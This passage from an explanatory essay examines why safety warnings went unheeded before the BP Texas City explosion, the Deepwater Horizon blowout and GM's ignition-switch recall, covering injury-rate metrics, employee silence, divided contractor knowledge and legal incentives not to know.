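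The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened relief valves that emptied into a "blowdown drum," a tank with a tall stack open to the air. The drum filled too, and liquid shot out of the stack. A flare would have burned off the release more safely, but neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until the two companies merged in 1999, had connected one. The liquid evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited at about 1:20 p.m. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

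Managers knew before the startup that the level gauge was faulty. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably exhausted.

### Who heard the earlier warnings

The closest parallel to the O-ring damage was a series of eight serious releases from the same drum between 1994 and 2004. Two caught fire, and six produced a cloud of vapor near the ground. One release in 1994 began much like the 2005 accident, with a faulty gauge and an overfilled tower. Staff recorded five as environmental releases and left the other three out of BP's databases. The Chemical Safety Board gives inconsistent figures, from none to three, for how many of the eight were investigated.

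High liquid levels had also become ordinary, which made them what Vaughan calls a routine signal. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it. BP had software that could alert managers when a unit ran outside its limits, but nobody had activated the reporting feature or set an upper limit for this tower.

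Those signs stopped near the bottom of the reporting chain. Broader warnings about the refinery went much higher:

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A study found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | The site's director and executives in London | A second study blamed a decade of maintenance cuts; new spending went mostly to docks, tanks and utilities, not the processing units |
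| September 2003 | An audit called the condition of the refinery's equipment "poor" | The site's director | The plant's written response pointed to the 2005 budget, more than a year away |
| March 2004 | Internal auditors found that many BP businesses tolerated rule-breaking and understood major hazards poorly | The head of refining and marketing | Reviews of work rules and vehicle safety |
| October 2004 | The plant manager presented the year's fatal accidents | The head of refining and marketing and the senior executive team | Programs to make workers follow the rules |
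| January 2005 | A survey by the Telos Group, a consulting firm, found widespread fear of a catastrophe | Plant leaders and, in February, two refining vice presidents | Praise from executives for the plant's response, according to the plant manager |

The October presentation shows how a warning can reach executives but misidentify the cause of the danger. Three workers had died at Texas City that year, and a ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire. The plant manager, Don Parus, showed the executives photographs of the dead. But the presentation mainly blamed workers for taking risks and ignoring rules, although two of the year's three major accidents involved the refinery's equipment and processes. People at the plant had evidence for a better explanation. In August, its process safety manager had told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses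 from process accidents so far that year.

Parus then commissioned the Telos survey because he wanted the "brutal facts." Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reported that workers also ranked "making money" as management's top priority and "people" as its lowest. ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006) cited a CBS report that Parus told his bosses in London that most workers felt the plant was unsafe.

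On February 20, 2005, the refinery's health and safety manager wrote in an email that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening." A business plan dated March 15 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On March 17, six days before the explosion, Parus summarized the Telos findings for his supervisors and told them that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever."

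### How an improving injury rate blocked the warnings

Parus could say this because BP measured safety by the injury rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked.

This is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year. BP counted a death as one injury, the same as a much less serious accident. Most of the injuries come from falls, cuts and similar accidents. Preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases is a separate discipline called process safety, which depends on tasks like inspecting pipes and repairing gauges.

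A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of an explosion rises. Consider a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, or 1.0 per 100 workers. A campaign about gloves and ladders cuts the injuries to 14 a year, or 0.7 per 100 workers. Over the same period, maintenance gets worse and the yearly chance of a major explosion doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent. If an explosion would kill 15 people, the expected number of deaths from explosions rises from 0.15 to 0.30 a year. But there would still be no major explosion in 98 years out of 100, so managers would usually see only the 30 percent drop in injuries.

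The refinery's actual injury and leak figures also moved in opposite directions. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to the head of refining and marketing. Leaks and other escapes of hazardous material rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, since near-miss reports at the refinery also more than doubled over those years. But the equipment was also breaking down more. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 U.S. refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

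BP's vice president for refining safety told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is the clearest evidence that reliance on the injury rate kept a warning from being acted on. Even if the rate accurately measured falls and cuts, executives were wrong to use it to judge the risk of an explosion.

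The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Before the explosion, it had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998.

After three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, British investigators had also criticized the company for relying on injury figures to judge the danger of a major accident. BP's safety staff then promised a committee of the company's directors that they would track leaks and overdue inspections. The Baker panel found no discussion of either measure's results in the committee's later annual reports. At Texas City, overdue inspections rose from 1,641 in 2003 to 1,788 in 2004.

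### Bonuses and budget cuts

BP's bonus plan reinforced the focus on injuries. Cost targets determined half of the bonus at Texas City, and safety determined 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the plan. The plan had also rewarded the refinery for completing process safety repairs and other corrective actions on time, but BP dropped that measure in 2003. The share completed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the decline to the change. Executives raised the refinery's bonus scores even after three deaths in 2004.

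Budget cuts made the equipment worse and discouraged people from objecting. After the 1999 merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and Texas City nearly did. The manager of another BP refinery thought the target was unsafe and refused to meet it in full. In late 2004, refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut, this time in capital spending. Parus argued that Texas City was in no condition for it and got less than half of the money restored.

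BP increased maintenance spending at Texas City by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went to fixing breakdowns. An industry comparison then showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar plants, and managers set a goal of bringing its spending down to their level. Repairs resulting from earlier neglect had probably helped make the refinery look overfunded. Executives therefore had a second accurate but misleading figure, which gave them some reason to doubt a plant manager who asked for more money.

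The Baker panel did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funding from safety projects to save money. But the Chemical Safety Board named cost-cutting and production pressure from executives as a cause of the refinery's poor process safety.

### Where the two investigations differ on what executives knew

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers at Texas City and at BP Group, the London-based parent, had received "numerous warning signals" since 2002. The Baker panel found, more cautiously, that executives "either did not receive refinery-specific information" that pointed to process safety problems at some refineries, or did not respond effectively.

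Part of the difference comes from what each group set out to do. BP set up the panel, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, to review safety at all five of its American refineries. The Chemical Safety Board noted when it released its own findings that the panel's job did not include finding the causes of the explosion. The panel also never spoke directly with BP's directors. It paid particular attention to BP's formal reports, which combined the figures from all the refineries before they reached the top of the refining and marketing business, while the Chemical Safety Board followed individual emails, studies and presentations about one refinery.

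The Chemical Safety Board's evidence is stronger for the executives who ran refining. They received the 2002 study and saw the October and February presentations, so Texas City was only partly a failure to pass warnings up. The main failures at their level were in interpreting the warnings and deciding what to do. In their defense, the warnings described a refinery in bad condition but did not single out this tower or the trailers beside it.

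There is less evidence about BP's chief executive and directors. In its 2004 risk report to the chief executive, the refining and marketing business described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths at Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board says safety reports to group executives and directors omitted all three of the refinery's major accidents. But the Baker panel quotes a report to the directors' committee that mentioned the March 2004 fire and attributed it to failings in process safety. At least some directors therefore had a sign of the problem, though it probably did not show how bad Texas City was.

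Safety problems continued at the refinery after both investigations. According to PBS (2010), OSHA fined BP $87 million in 2009 for failing to fix many of the problems behind the explosion, and four more workers had died at the refinery by mid-2010. BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster also happened in 2010.

### Why employees keep quiet

Many near misses at Texas City went unreported, perhaps partly out of fear. The business plan of March 2005 said that staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences." Executives' decisions do not explain why so many reports were missing.

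Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Of these, 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. They gave several reasons, and many gave more than one:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
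|---|---|
| Lack of experience or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

About as many people mentioned futility as punishment, which is broadly consistent with Reitzig and Maciejovsky's finding that people stop sending ideas up the hierarchy when their effort seems to make no difference. A ban on retaliation would address only the punishment.

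Silence also seems to spread. Twenty-six of the 34 said colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken proposed in 2000 that employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or futile, partly by watching what happens to others. They called the result organizational silence. It could badly mislead managers, who may think there is no problem because nobody mentions it to them, even when everyone else knows about it.

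Psychologists have also found that people avoid passing on bad news even when no boss is involved, because delivering it is uncomfortable. Research on this "mum effect" began around 1970. Milliken and colleagues explain that rank seems to make it worse, and several older studies found that subordinates played down bad news when reporting to superiors. In some of those studies, people who wanted promotion or distrusted their boss did this most, but the results were inconsistent.

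More recently, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. They found that people who felt powerless were more likely to keep quiet, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up* adds that the effect was much weaker when people thought their supervisor was open to input.

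This research is better at showing why people stay silent than how often they do so about a serious danger. The 40 interviewees were volunteers from part-time business school classes who knew the study was about speaking up, and each accounts for 2.5 percentage points in the table. They were explaining their own past decisions, mostly about colleagues' poor work, pay or office procedures rather than hazards like a tower full of flammable liquid. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but participants do not risk a career or a long working relationship. Surveys cover real workplaces, but they cannot easily show whether feeling powerless causes silence or results from it.

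Workers at Texas City had good reason to think that reporting was futile. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33 percent of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations. Telos heard many stories of dangerous conditions that continued after workers pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now."

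## The Deepwater Horizon blowout and knowledge divided among three companies

Three companies shared the work on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, whereas the managers at Texas City worked for the same company as the executives they were warning. Each of the three companies knew things about the well that the others needed to know. The well, called Macondo, blew out on April 20, 2010. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Nearly 5 million barrels of oil went into the sea.

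### Who did what on the rig

BP had bought the right to drill at the site, which made it the operator, the company legally in charge of the well. Its engineers in Houston designed the well and wrote the drilling instructions. But only seven of the 126 people on the rig were BP employees, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Two of the seven were well site leaders, who took turns making BP's decisions on board. Transocean owned the rig, and its 79 employees there did most of the drilling. Halliburton designed the cement and pumped it into the well. One of its subsidiaries also supplied two specialists who watched the well's data for signs of trouble.

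The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), approved BP's permits, but its staff lacked the training or experience to judge the overall risk of such a well. Four days before the blowout, BP asked to set a cement plug 2,000 feet deeper than the rules allowed, and MMS agreed in less than 80 minutes.

By April 20 the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well for another rig to complete. A column of heavy drilling fluid, known as mud, had been holding back the oil and gas. The crew was replacing much of the mud with lighter seawater, which left the cement at the bottom of the well to keep the oil and gas out, but the cement failed. The crew apparently realized this only when mud poured onto the rig floor, less than ten minutes before the first explosion at 9:49 p.m.

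### The cement tests

Ordinary cement might have cracked the weak rock around the well, so BP and Halliburton chose a lighter cement foamed with nitrogen. The foam has to stay stable until the cement sets. If the gas escapes, the cement becomes too dense or uneven and may not seal the well. Halliburton's laboratory in Louisiana tested the foam four times in 2010, aiming for a density of 14.5 pounds per gallon:

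| Test | Density at the top and bottom of the sample | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | 16.8 and 17.6 | Not before the cement job |
| February 17 | 15.9 and 15.9 | March 8 |
| April 13 | 15.7 and 15.1 | Never |
| April 18 | 15.0 and 15.0 | April 26, six days after the blowout |

The cement clearly failed the first three tests, and whether it passed the fourth was arguable. The laboratory had heated the cement for three hours before the fourth test, longer than for any of the others, and several industry experts thought this made a good result more likely.

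Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cement specialist, had an office in BP's building, close to the engineers who needed the results to decide whether to change the recipe and how far to rely on the cement afterwards. On April 17 he sent them other laboratory data but not the failed test of April 13. BP's own guidance stressed timely testing, and Brian Morel, one of its engineers, had asked on April 1 for the data "well in advance." But BP did not insist on seeing the stability results before the job began.

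BP also overlooked the failed result it had. Halliburton had sent the February 17 figures six weeks before the cement job, in a technical report with no explanation of what counted as a pass, and BP's engineers apparently never examined them. The engineers also did not show any laboratory data to BP's in-house cement expert, who raised several concerns as soon as he saw the recipe after the accident. The engineers already distrusted Gagliano's work and had asked Halliburton to replace him, but they did not check his work more closely in the meantime. In 2007 a consultant had told BP that Halliburton's laboratory reports were hard to evaluate and often incomplete.

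Halliburton was also missing information about the centralizers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP used six, although it had flown 15 more to the rig. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that BP did not tell Halliburton the number, and that a Halliburton engineer learned it by overhearing a conversation.

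Halliburton (2011) accused the commission of selectively omitting information. The company argued that the February tests used a different recipe, that its staff had run the April 13 test incorrectly, and that the last test had finished before the cement job and succeeded. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone at Halliburton had read the last result in time, and Halliburton refused to provide witnesses who could explain its records. Chevron had tested the same recipe for the commission in 2010 and could not produce a stable foam in any of nine tests. In ENR's *Halliburton Rebuts Contention It Botched Gulf Mud Mix*, Halliburton denied that unstable cement had caused the explosion but admitted that it had not tested the final mixture for stability. The foam was very likely unstable, but nobody has proved that this made the cement fail. BP had also pumped a small volume of cement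 at a low rate, which added to the risk.

### The pressure test and the engineers on shore

The crew had one more chance to discover the problem, a negative pressure test on the afternoon and evening of April 20. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside, closes the well and waits. If the pressure inside rises, oil or gas is leaking in.

The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and it came back each time. The last time it rose from zero to 1,400 pounds per square inch, about what the crew would have seen with no cement in the well. The well site leaders then tried the kill line, a second pipe into the same space. Its pressure stayed at zero for 30 minutes, possibly because the line was blocked, while the drill pipe still read 1,400. Two open pipes into the same space should show the same pressure, but the group accepted the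 second result and decided that the well was sound.

According to BP's witnesses, the Transocean supervisor Jason Anderson attributed the reading to a "bladder effect," in which heavy mud pressing on a rubber seal raises the pressure below it. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Anderson died in the explosion and Transocean disputes the account, so it is uncertain who persuaded whom. Bob Kaluza, one of BP's well site leaders, was still defending the theory days later, which suggests he believed it.

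BP's engineers in Houston needed these readings. They were better able to interpret them than the people running the test, and they knew how many risks they had taken with the cement. They had not stressed those risks to the people running the test. But no rule required anyone to call the engineers. MMS did not require the test, neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for it, and BP's plan for calls to shore did not mention it. When the commission asked about a policy, BP's Mark Bly called it "sort of the behavior that we expect from people."

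A call to Houston might well have saved the rig. Four members of the team there later said they would have insisted on more testing. They were speaking in hindsight, but the Chief Counsel's team believed them because everyone it had spoken to rejected Kaluza's theory. Pat O'Bryan, BP's head of drilling in the Gulf, replied with several lines of question marks when he read the theory after the accident. He had been touring the rig on the day of the blowout, but the well site leaders did not consult him.

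One engineer on shore, Mark Hafle, did hear about the test. He telephoned from Houston shortly before 9 p.m., about an hour after it ended, with the rig's data on his screen. Donald Vidrine, the other well site leader, told him that there had been issues with the test but that the crew had resolved them. Vidrine may also have mentioned the 1,400 psi reading. Investigators found no sign that Hafle pursued the matter. As with the foam analysis on Columbia, a reassuring conclusion had replaced the reasons for doubt. A call to shore therefore helps only if the person there examines the readings independently.

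### The near miss in the North Sea

Transocean had nearly had the same accident four months earlier. On December 23, 2009, one of its crews in the North Sea was replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative pressure test. The barrier they had tested failed, and mud shot onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean lost 11 days of work and more than £5 million.

Transocean drew the right lesson but did not get it to its crews in the Gulf of Mexico. In a presentation for a conference call in March, it warned that "tested barriers can fail," but only North Sea supervisors were on the call. On April 5 it posted a short advisory on a computer system open to the whole fleet but did not tell the Deepwater Horizon's crew about it. On April 14 it sent a fuller version only to North Sea staff, with a title about "completion," a later phase of work on a well.

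The Deepwater Horizon's crew needed this warning, and so did BP, which wrote the instructions for replacing the mud. The crew could have received it through the fleetwide system, but Transocean had filed the event under a different region and phase of work from theirs. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone connected with the rig had seen either advisory.

Transocean replied that the North Sea barrier was a mechanical valve, not cement, and that the April 5 advisory only repeated good practice the crew already knew. But there is no evidence that the crew followed any of its five steps on the night of the blowout.

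Reading the advisory might not have changed what they did. On March 8, fluid leaked into the Macondo well itself, and four of the people who would be monitoring it on April 20 took about half an hour to notice. BP circulated the lessons and told both contractors to watch the well more closely. John Guide, who supervised the well site leaders, later conceded that the extra attention had apparently lasted only until the pressure test. Even people who had experienced a near miss on the same well relaxed once they believed it was sealed. The Chief Counsel's team noted the same overconfidence in the North Sea.

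According to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012), the Chemical Safety Board found that year that BP and Transocean had concentrated on preventing injuries to workers, as BP had at Texas City, and had all but ignored the lessons of two recent near misses.

### How contracts divide knowledge

The cement results were the only one of the three pieces of information that one company held and another needed. Transocean did not pass news of its near miss from one of its regions to another, and BP had no rule requiring contact between its people on the rig and its engineers on shore. Both mistakes could have happened even if one company had done all the work. The contracts made matters worse because each company could treat finding out what it did not know as another company's job.

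Halliburton's Gagliano did not suggest a further check on the cement once it was in place. He said that this was not the company's role and that he "was never asked." Transocean described its crew as tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret a complex test, but BP's well site leaders had deferred to that crew's experience. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) described a gap between operator and drilling contractor, and between "work as imagined" and "work as done."

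An invented example shows how much a group can lose by dividing its knowledge. Suppose one cement job in 20 fails, so the odds of failure are 1 to 19. There are three independent warning signs, each three times as likely before a failure as before a success. A company that knows of one sign should put the odds at 3 to 19, a chance of about 14 percent. Someone who knew of all three would put them at

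(1 / 19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 / 19,

a chance of about 59 percent. If each company holds one sign, all three can reasonably go ahead with a job that will probably fail. The same could happen between an AI developer and the companies that supply or host its systems. The example fits the cement better than the pressure test, where the drill pipe reading was enough to reveal the leak by itself.

Liability gives companies another reason to say less. A contractor that reports its own failed test gives its customer evidence to use in a lawsuit, and one that criticizes the customer's design may become partly responsible for it. Contracts can also shift the cost of an accident. Halliburton told the Oil & Gas Journal that a court had required BP, under their contract, to cover compensatory claims against Halliburton, and Transocean called the division of liability "industry-standard." A contractor protected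 in this way has less financial reason to prevent an accident, though it should also be less afraid to report problems.

The Chief Counsel's team did not establish that fear of liability kept anyone quiet before the blowout. It thought Halliburton's staff might not have known about the test results or might not have considered them serious. There is better evidence that legal worries restricted information after the blowout. One well site leader invoked his right not to incriminate himself, and Halliburton declined further interviews, comparing them to adversarial depositions. According to Oil IT Journal's *More on Macondo*, legal considerations also limited what the Chemical Safety Board could learn from BP and Transocean.

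In 2014 federal judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. These percentages divide legal responsibility and do not measure how much each missing piece of information contributed. Courthouse News reported that Barbier called BP's conduct reckless and the other two companies' negligent. He found that the spill resulted from gross negligence and willful misconduct by BP's exploration unit (U.S. District Court, 2015). Transocean's own investigators named risk management and communication as one of four underlying causes, according to Upstream.

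### What changed offshore

By early 2011 BP had apparently begun to require a call to shore about every negative pressure test, even if the result looked normal, so that getting help didn't depend on people on the rig recognizing that they needed it. BP was also hiring more cement experts and writing standards for when to consult them. Regulators proposed that companies describe their negative pressure tests in permit applications. New federal rules required operators to run a Safety and Environmental Management System, a written program for finding and controlling hazards.

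Checking that contractors have such programs may not be enough. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) pointed out that many operators already audited their contractors' safety, but gaps in the contractors' systems still led to accidents.

The Chemical Safety Board was not convinced that the new rules had worked. In a draft report of April 2016, it found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance continues to exist" in the Gulf (quoted in ISHN, 2016). This is the agency's judgment about culture, not a measured change in risk. Several years without another blowout on this scale would not show whether the rules had worked, because such blowouts were already rare before 2010.

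In the *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), the Board also found that a gap remained between the responsibilities of operators and drilling contractors. Industry groups had tried to fill it with voluntary guidance. The new rules provided for workers to take part in safety management but did not require contractors to participate. A program limited to the operator's employees would have included seven of the 126 people on board the Deepwater Horizon.

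## General Motors' ignition switch and the legal reasons for not knowing

On February 7, 2014, General Motors (GM) told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, that a faulty ignition switch could disable the airbags in some of its small cars. GM's engineers had known since 2002 that the switch was too weak, and its lawyers had handled claims from related crashes since about 2006. Unlike the missing knowledge at Macondo, which was spread over three companies, this knowledge was all inside GM, but people there had some legal reasons not to combine it.

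### A weak switch and an unchanged part number

*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) is the fullest account and draws on interviews with about 230 people. Anton Valukas is a former federal prosecutor whose law firm GM hired after the recall. GM later admitted the facts in a statement attached to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015). That statement supports most of Valukas's account and in places goes further.

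A spring-loaded plunger held the ignition in the "Run" position. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn it out of Run, about the twist of a 150-gram weight on a ten-centimeter lever. The switch repeatedly failed the supplier's tests, but the engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it. In cars such as the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet Cobalt, a driver's knee could turn the key to "Accessory," which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and shut down the computer that fires the airbags.

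Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon reported stalls, but the engineers decided that a stall was not a safety problem. Some GM employees had understood since 2001 that a loss of power would disable the airbags. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas told senators that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know this.

GM's committees did not treat the fault as a safety defect, so they weighed each repair against its cost. They rejected a new key that would have greatly reduced the stalls for less than a dollar a car. In March 2005, engineers presented two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. The Cobalt's performance manager thought losing power steering was dangerous enough to justify a repair at any price, but lost the argument.

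In February 2005 GM had warned dealers that the cars could stall. Later that year it replaced the warning with a bulletin that offered customers an insert for the key but left out the word "stall." The senior manager of product investigations, the group responsible for problems in cars already on the road, ordered the word left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the insert over the next nine years.

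In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures were concentrated in older Cobalts but could not work out why. When one of them asked the engineer in 2012 what was different, he said that nothing relevant had changed.

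### Who connected the switch with the airbags

The airbag computer in a Cobalt recorded the position of the ignition during a crash. From July 2005, when a 16-year-old driver died in Maryland, GM therefore had data pointing to the switch. Several people worked out the connection well before the recall:

| Date | Who made the connection | What followed at GM |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A police officer and Indiana University researchers, after two teenagers died in Wisconsin | A GM lawyer forwarded the university's study to product investigations in July 2012 |
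| May 2009 | The supplier of the airbag computer, which gave it as one of two possible explanations | GM assigned an investigator two years later |
| Early 2011 | A GM engineer, who explained it to company lawyers | GM settled that case, and its lawyers asked product investigations to look into the crashes |
| Spring 2012 | GM engineers, who measured switches in a salvage yard, at first with fish scales from a bait shop | More than a year of meetings about the remedy and the cause |
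| April 2013 | A lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, killed in Georgia in 2010, who had x-rays of an old and a new switch | The investigator paused his work while an outside expert checked |

GM had a formal recall procedure that ended with a vote by three vice presidents. The switch entered the first stage in 2005 and the airbag failures did in 2007, but neither led to a recall. After engineers found the cause in 2012, staff discussed it "offline," outside the procedure, until November 2013. That month, GM told NHTSA that recall decisions took 13 days on average. The vice presidents met on December 17, asked for more study, and voted for a recall on January 31, 2014.

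Employees described a "GM nod," in which everyone at a meeting agreed on a plan and then did nothing, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not identify a decision-maker, as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). A warning can stall in a committee because everyone who attends can believe they have passed it on.

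In July 2012, a newly hired GM lawyer asked colleagues why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. They said engineers were working on a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

### Careful wording and small settlements

In a 2008 presentation, GM asked staff to avoid terms such as "deathtrap" and "widowmaker" in internal messages, CNNMoney (2014) reported. It recommended describing the facts instead, for example that a wiper ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes. That advice is reasonable, since factual descriptions are more useful to engineers. But NHTSA (2014) found that GM's training materials also discouraged the words "defect" and "dangerous." The duty to recall a car depends on whether it has a safety defect, so an engineer who avoids the word "defect" cannot easily tell a superior that the duty applies.

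Valukas found that some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. This does not establish that a lawyer told them so.

Settlements of up to $5 million did not need the approval of GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin. Committees below him handled them, and outside lawyers warned those committees more than once that a jury might award punitive damages. In July 2013 outside counsel wrote that the Melton family's lawyer could argue that GM "essentially has done nothing" about the switch for nine years. GM settled for $5 million, ending a lawsuit through which the family's lawyer was learning about the switch.

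Valukas blamed GM's lawyers for missing a trend in the claims. *A Failure to Start*, an article in the in-house lawyers' journal ACC Docket, objects that he never tested whether a trend existed. A company with thousands of parts will see claims about some of them rise for several years by chance, and people can tell which increases mattered only in hindsight. This is a fair criticism of that charge, but the lawyers did not need a trend to recognize the problem. By 2011 they had an engineer's explanation of why the airbags failed, and soon afterwards they had warnings about particular cases. The article also suggests that Valukas may have been too lenient with the senior lawyers, who had little contact with their juniors.

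Mary Barra became chief executive on January 15, 2014. She told Congress that she had heard in late December about an analysis of some problem with the Cobalt, and learned of the switch defect on January 31, the day of the vote. Millikin said he learned of it in February. Valukas cleared both. Rick Wagoner, an earlier chief executive, may have seen a presentation on stalling Cobalts about three weeks before he resigned in March 2009, according to Claims Journal (2014).

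At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), Senator Claire McCaskill asked how Millikin had kept his job and wanted to know "what he knew and why he didn't know it." Why he didn't know matters more here, because someone chose the $5 million threshold. It sorted cases by what they cost GM, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a car is.

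### Deaths, and whether anyone hid the defect

GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by then. The fund did not technically evaluate the crashes and ignored any negligence by the driver, Autoblog (2015) reported, and 61 percent of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as alcohol or an unfastened seatbelt. But the fund rejected more than 90 percent of all claims. The switch could therefore have caused fewer or more than 124 deaths.

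Prosecutors charged no individuals, but in September 2015 they charged GM with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA. They agreed to defer the case for three years in return for $900 million and GM's admissions. The Justice Department (2015) announced that an independent monitor would review GM's recall process.

Valukas had found incompetence and neglect but no deliberate cover-up. However, his firm also represented GM in the criminal investigation, and prosecutors addressed the 2015 agreement to him and two colleagues. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, called his report "a corporate defense against criminal charges." The Melton family's lawyers said that GM's documents contradicted him, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue, says plaintiff's lawyer*.

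The admitted facts suggest that both explanations are partly right. Until about 2011, most of the people making decisions about the Cobalt seem not to have understood that the switch disabled the airbags, which fits Vaughan's structural secrecy. But the order to leave "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin is the kind of evidence of deliberate concealment that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. Ignorance also cannot explain the 20 months from the spring of 2012, when certain staff knew of a deadly defect and kept it out of the recall process while they prepared their explanation. During those months, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag did not open.

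### Why a company may prefer not to know

Carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. Nobody at GM could notify the agency without a decision by the three vice presidents. A company that reads the rule literally can put off the deadline by putting off the decision. NHTSA does not accept that reading. In a consent order with the agency (2014), GM admitted that it had broken the law by failing to give notice, and it paid $35 million, then the largest civil penalty available. Congress had set no criminal penalty for late notice, so prosecutors had to charge other crimes that depend on what people knew.

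An invented example shows the incentive. A company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a part is dangerous. An investigation would cost $1 million and settle the question, and a recall would cost $100 million. If the part is dangerous and the company does nothing, it expects to pay injured people $60 million. The expected cost of investigating, and recalling the part if necessary, is

1 + 0.5 × 100 = $51 million,

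while the expected cost of not looking is 0.5 × 60 = $30 million. Suppose the law then adds a $200 million fine for knowingly hiding a defect. A company that has found the defect will now choose the recall, but not looking still costs only $30 million. If the fine applied whether or not the company knew, investigating would become the cheaper choice once the fine exceeded $42 million.

Nobody has shown that anyone at GM reasoned this way, and not knowing was expensive. Reuters, cited by Autoblog, put GM's total spending on the switch by the end of 2015 at more than $2 billion.

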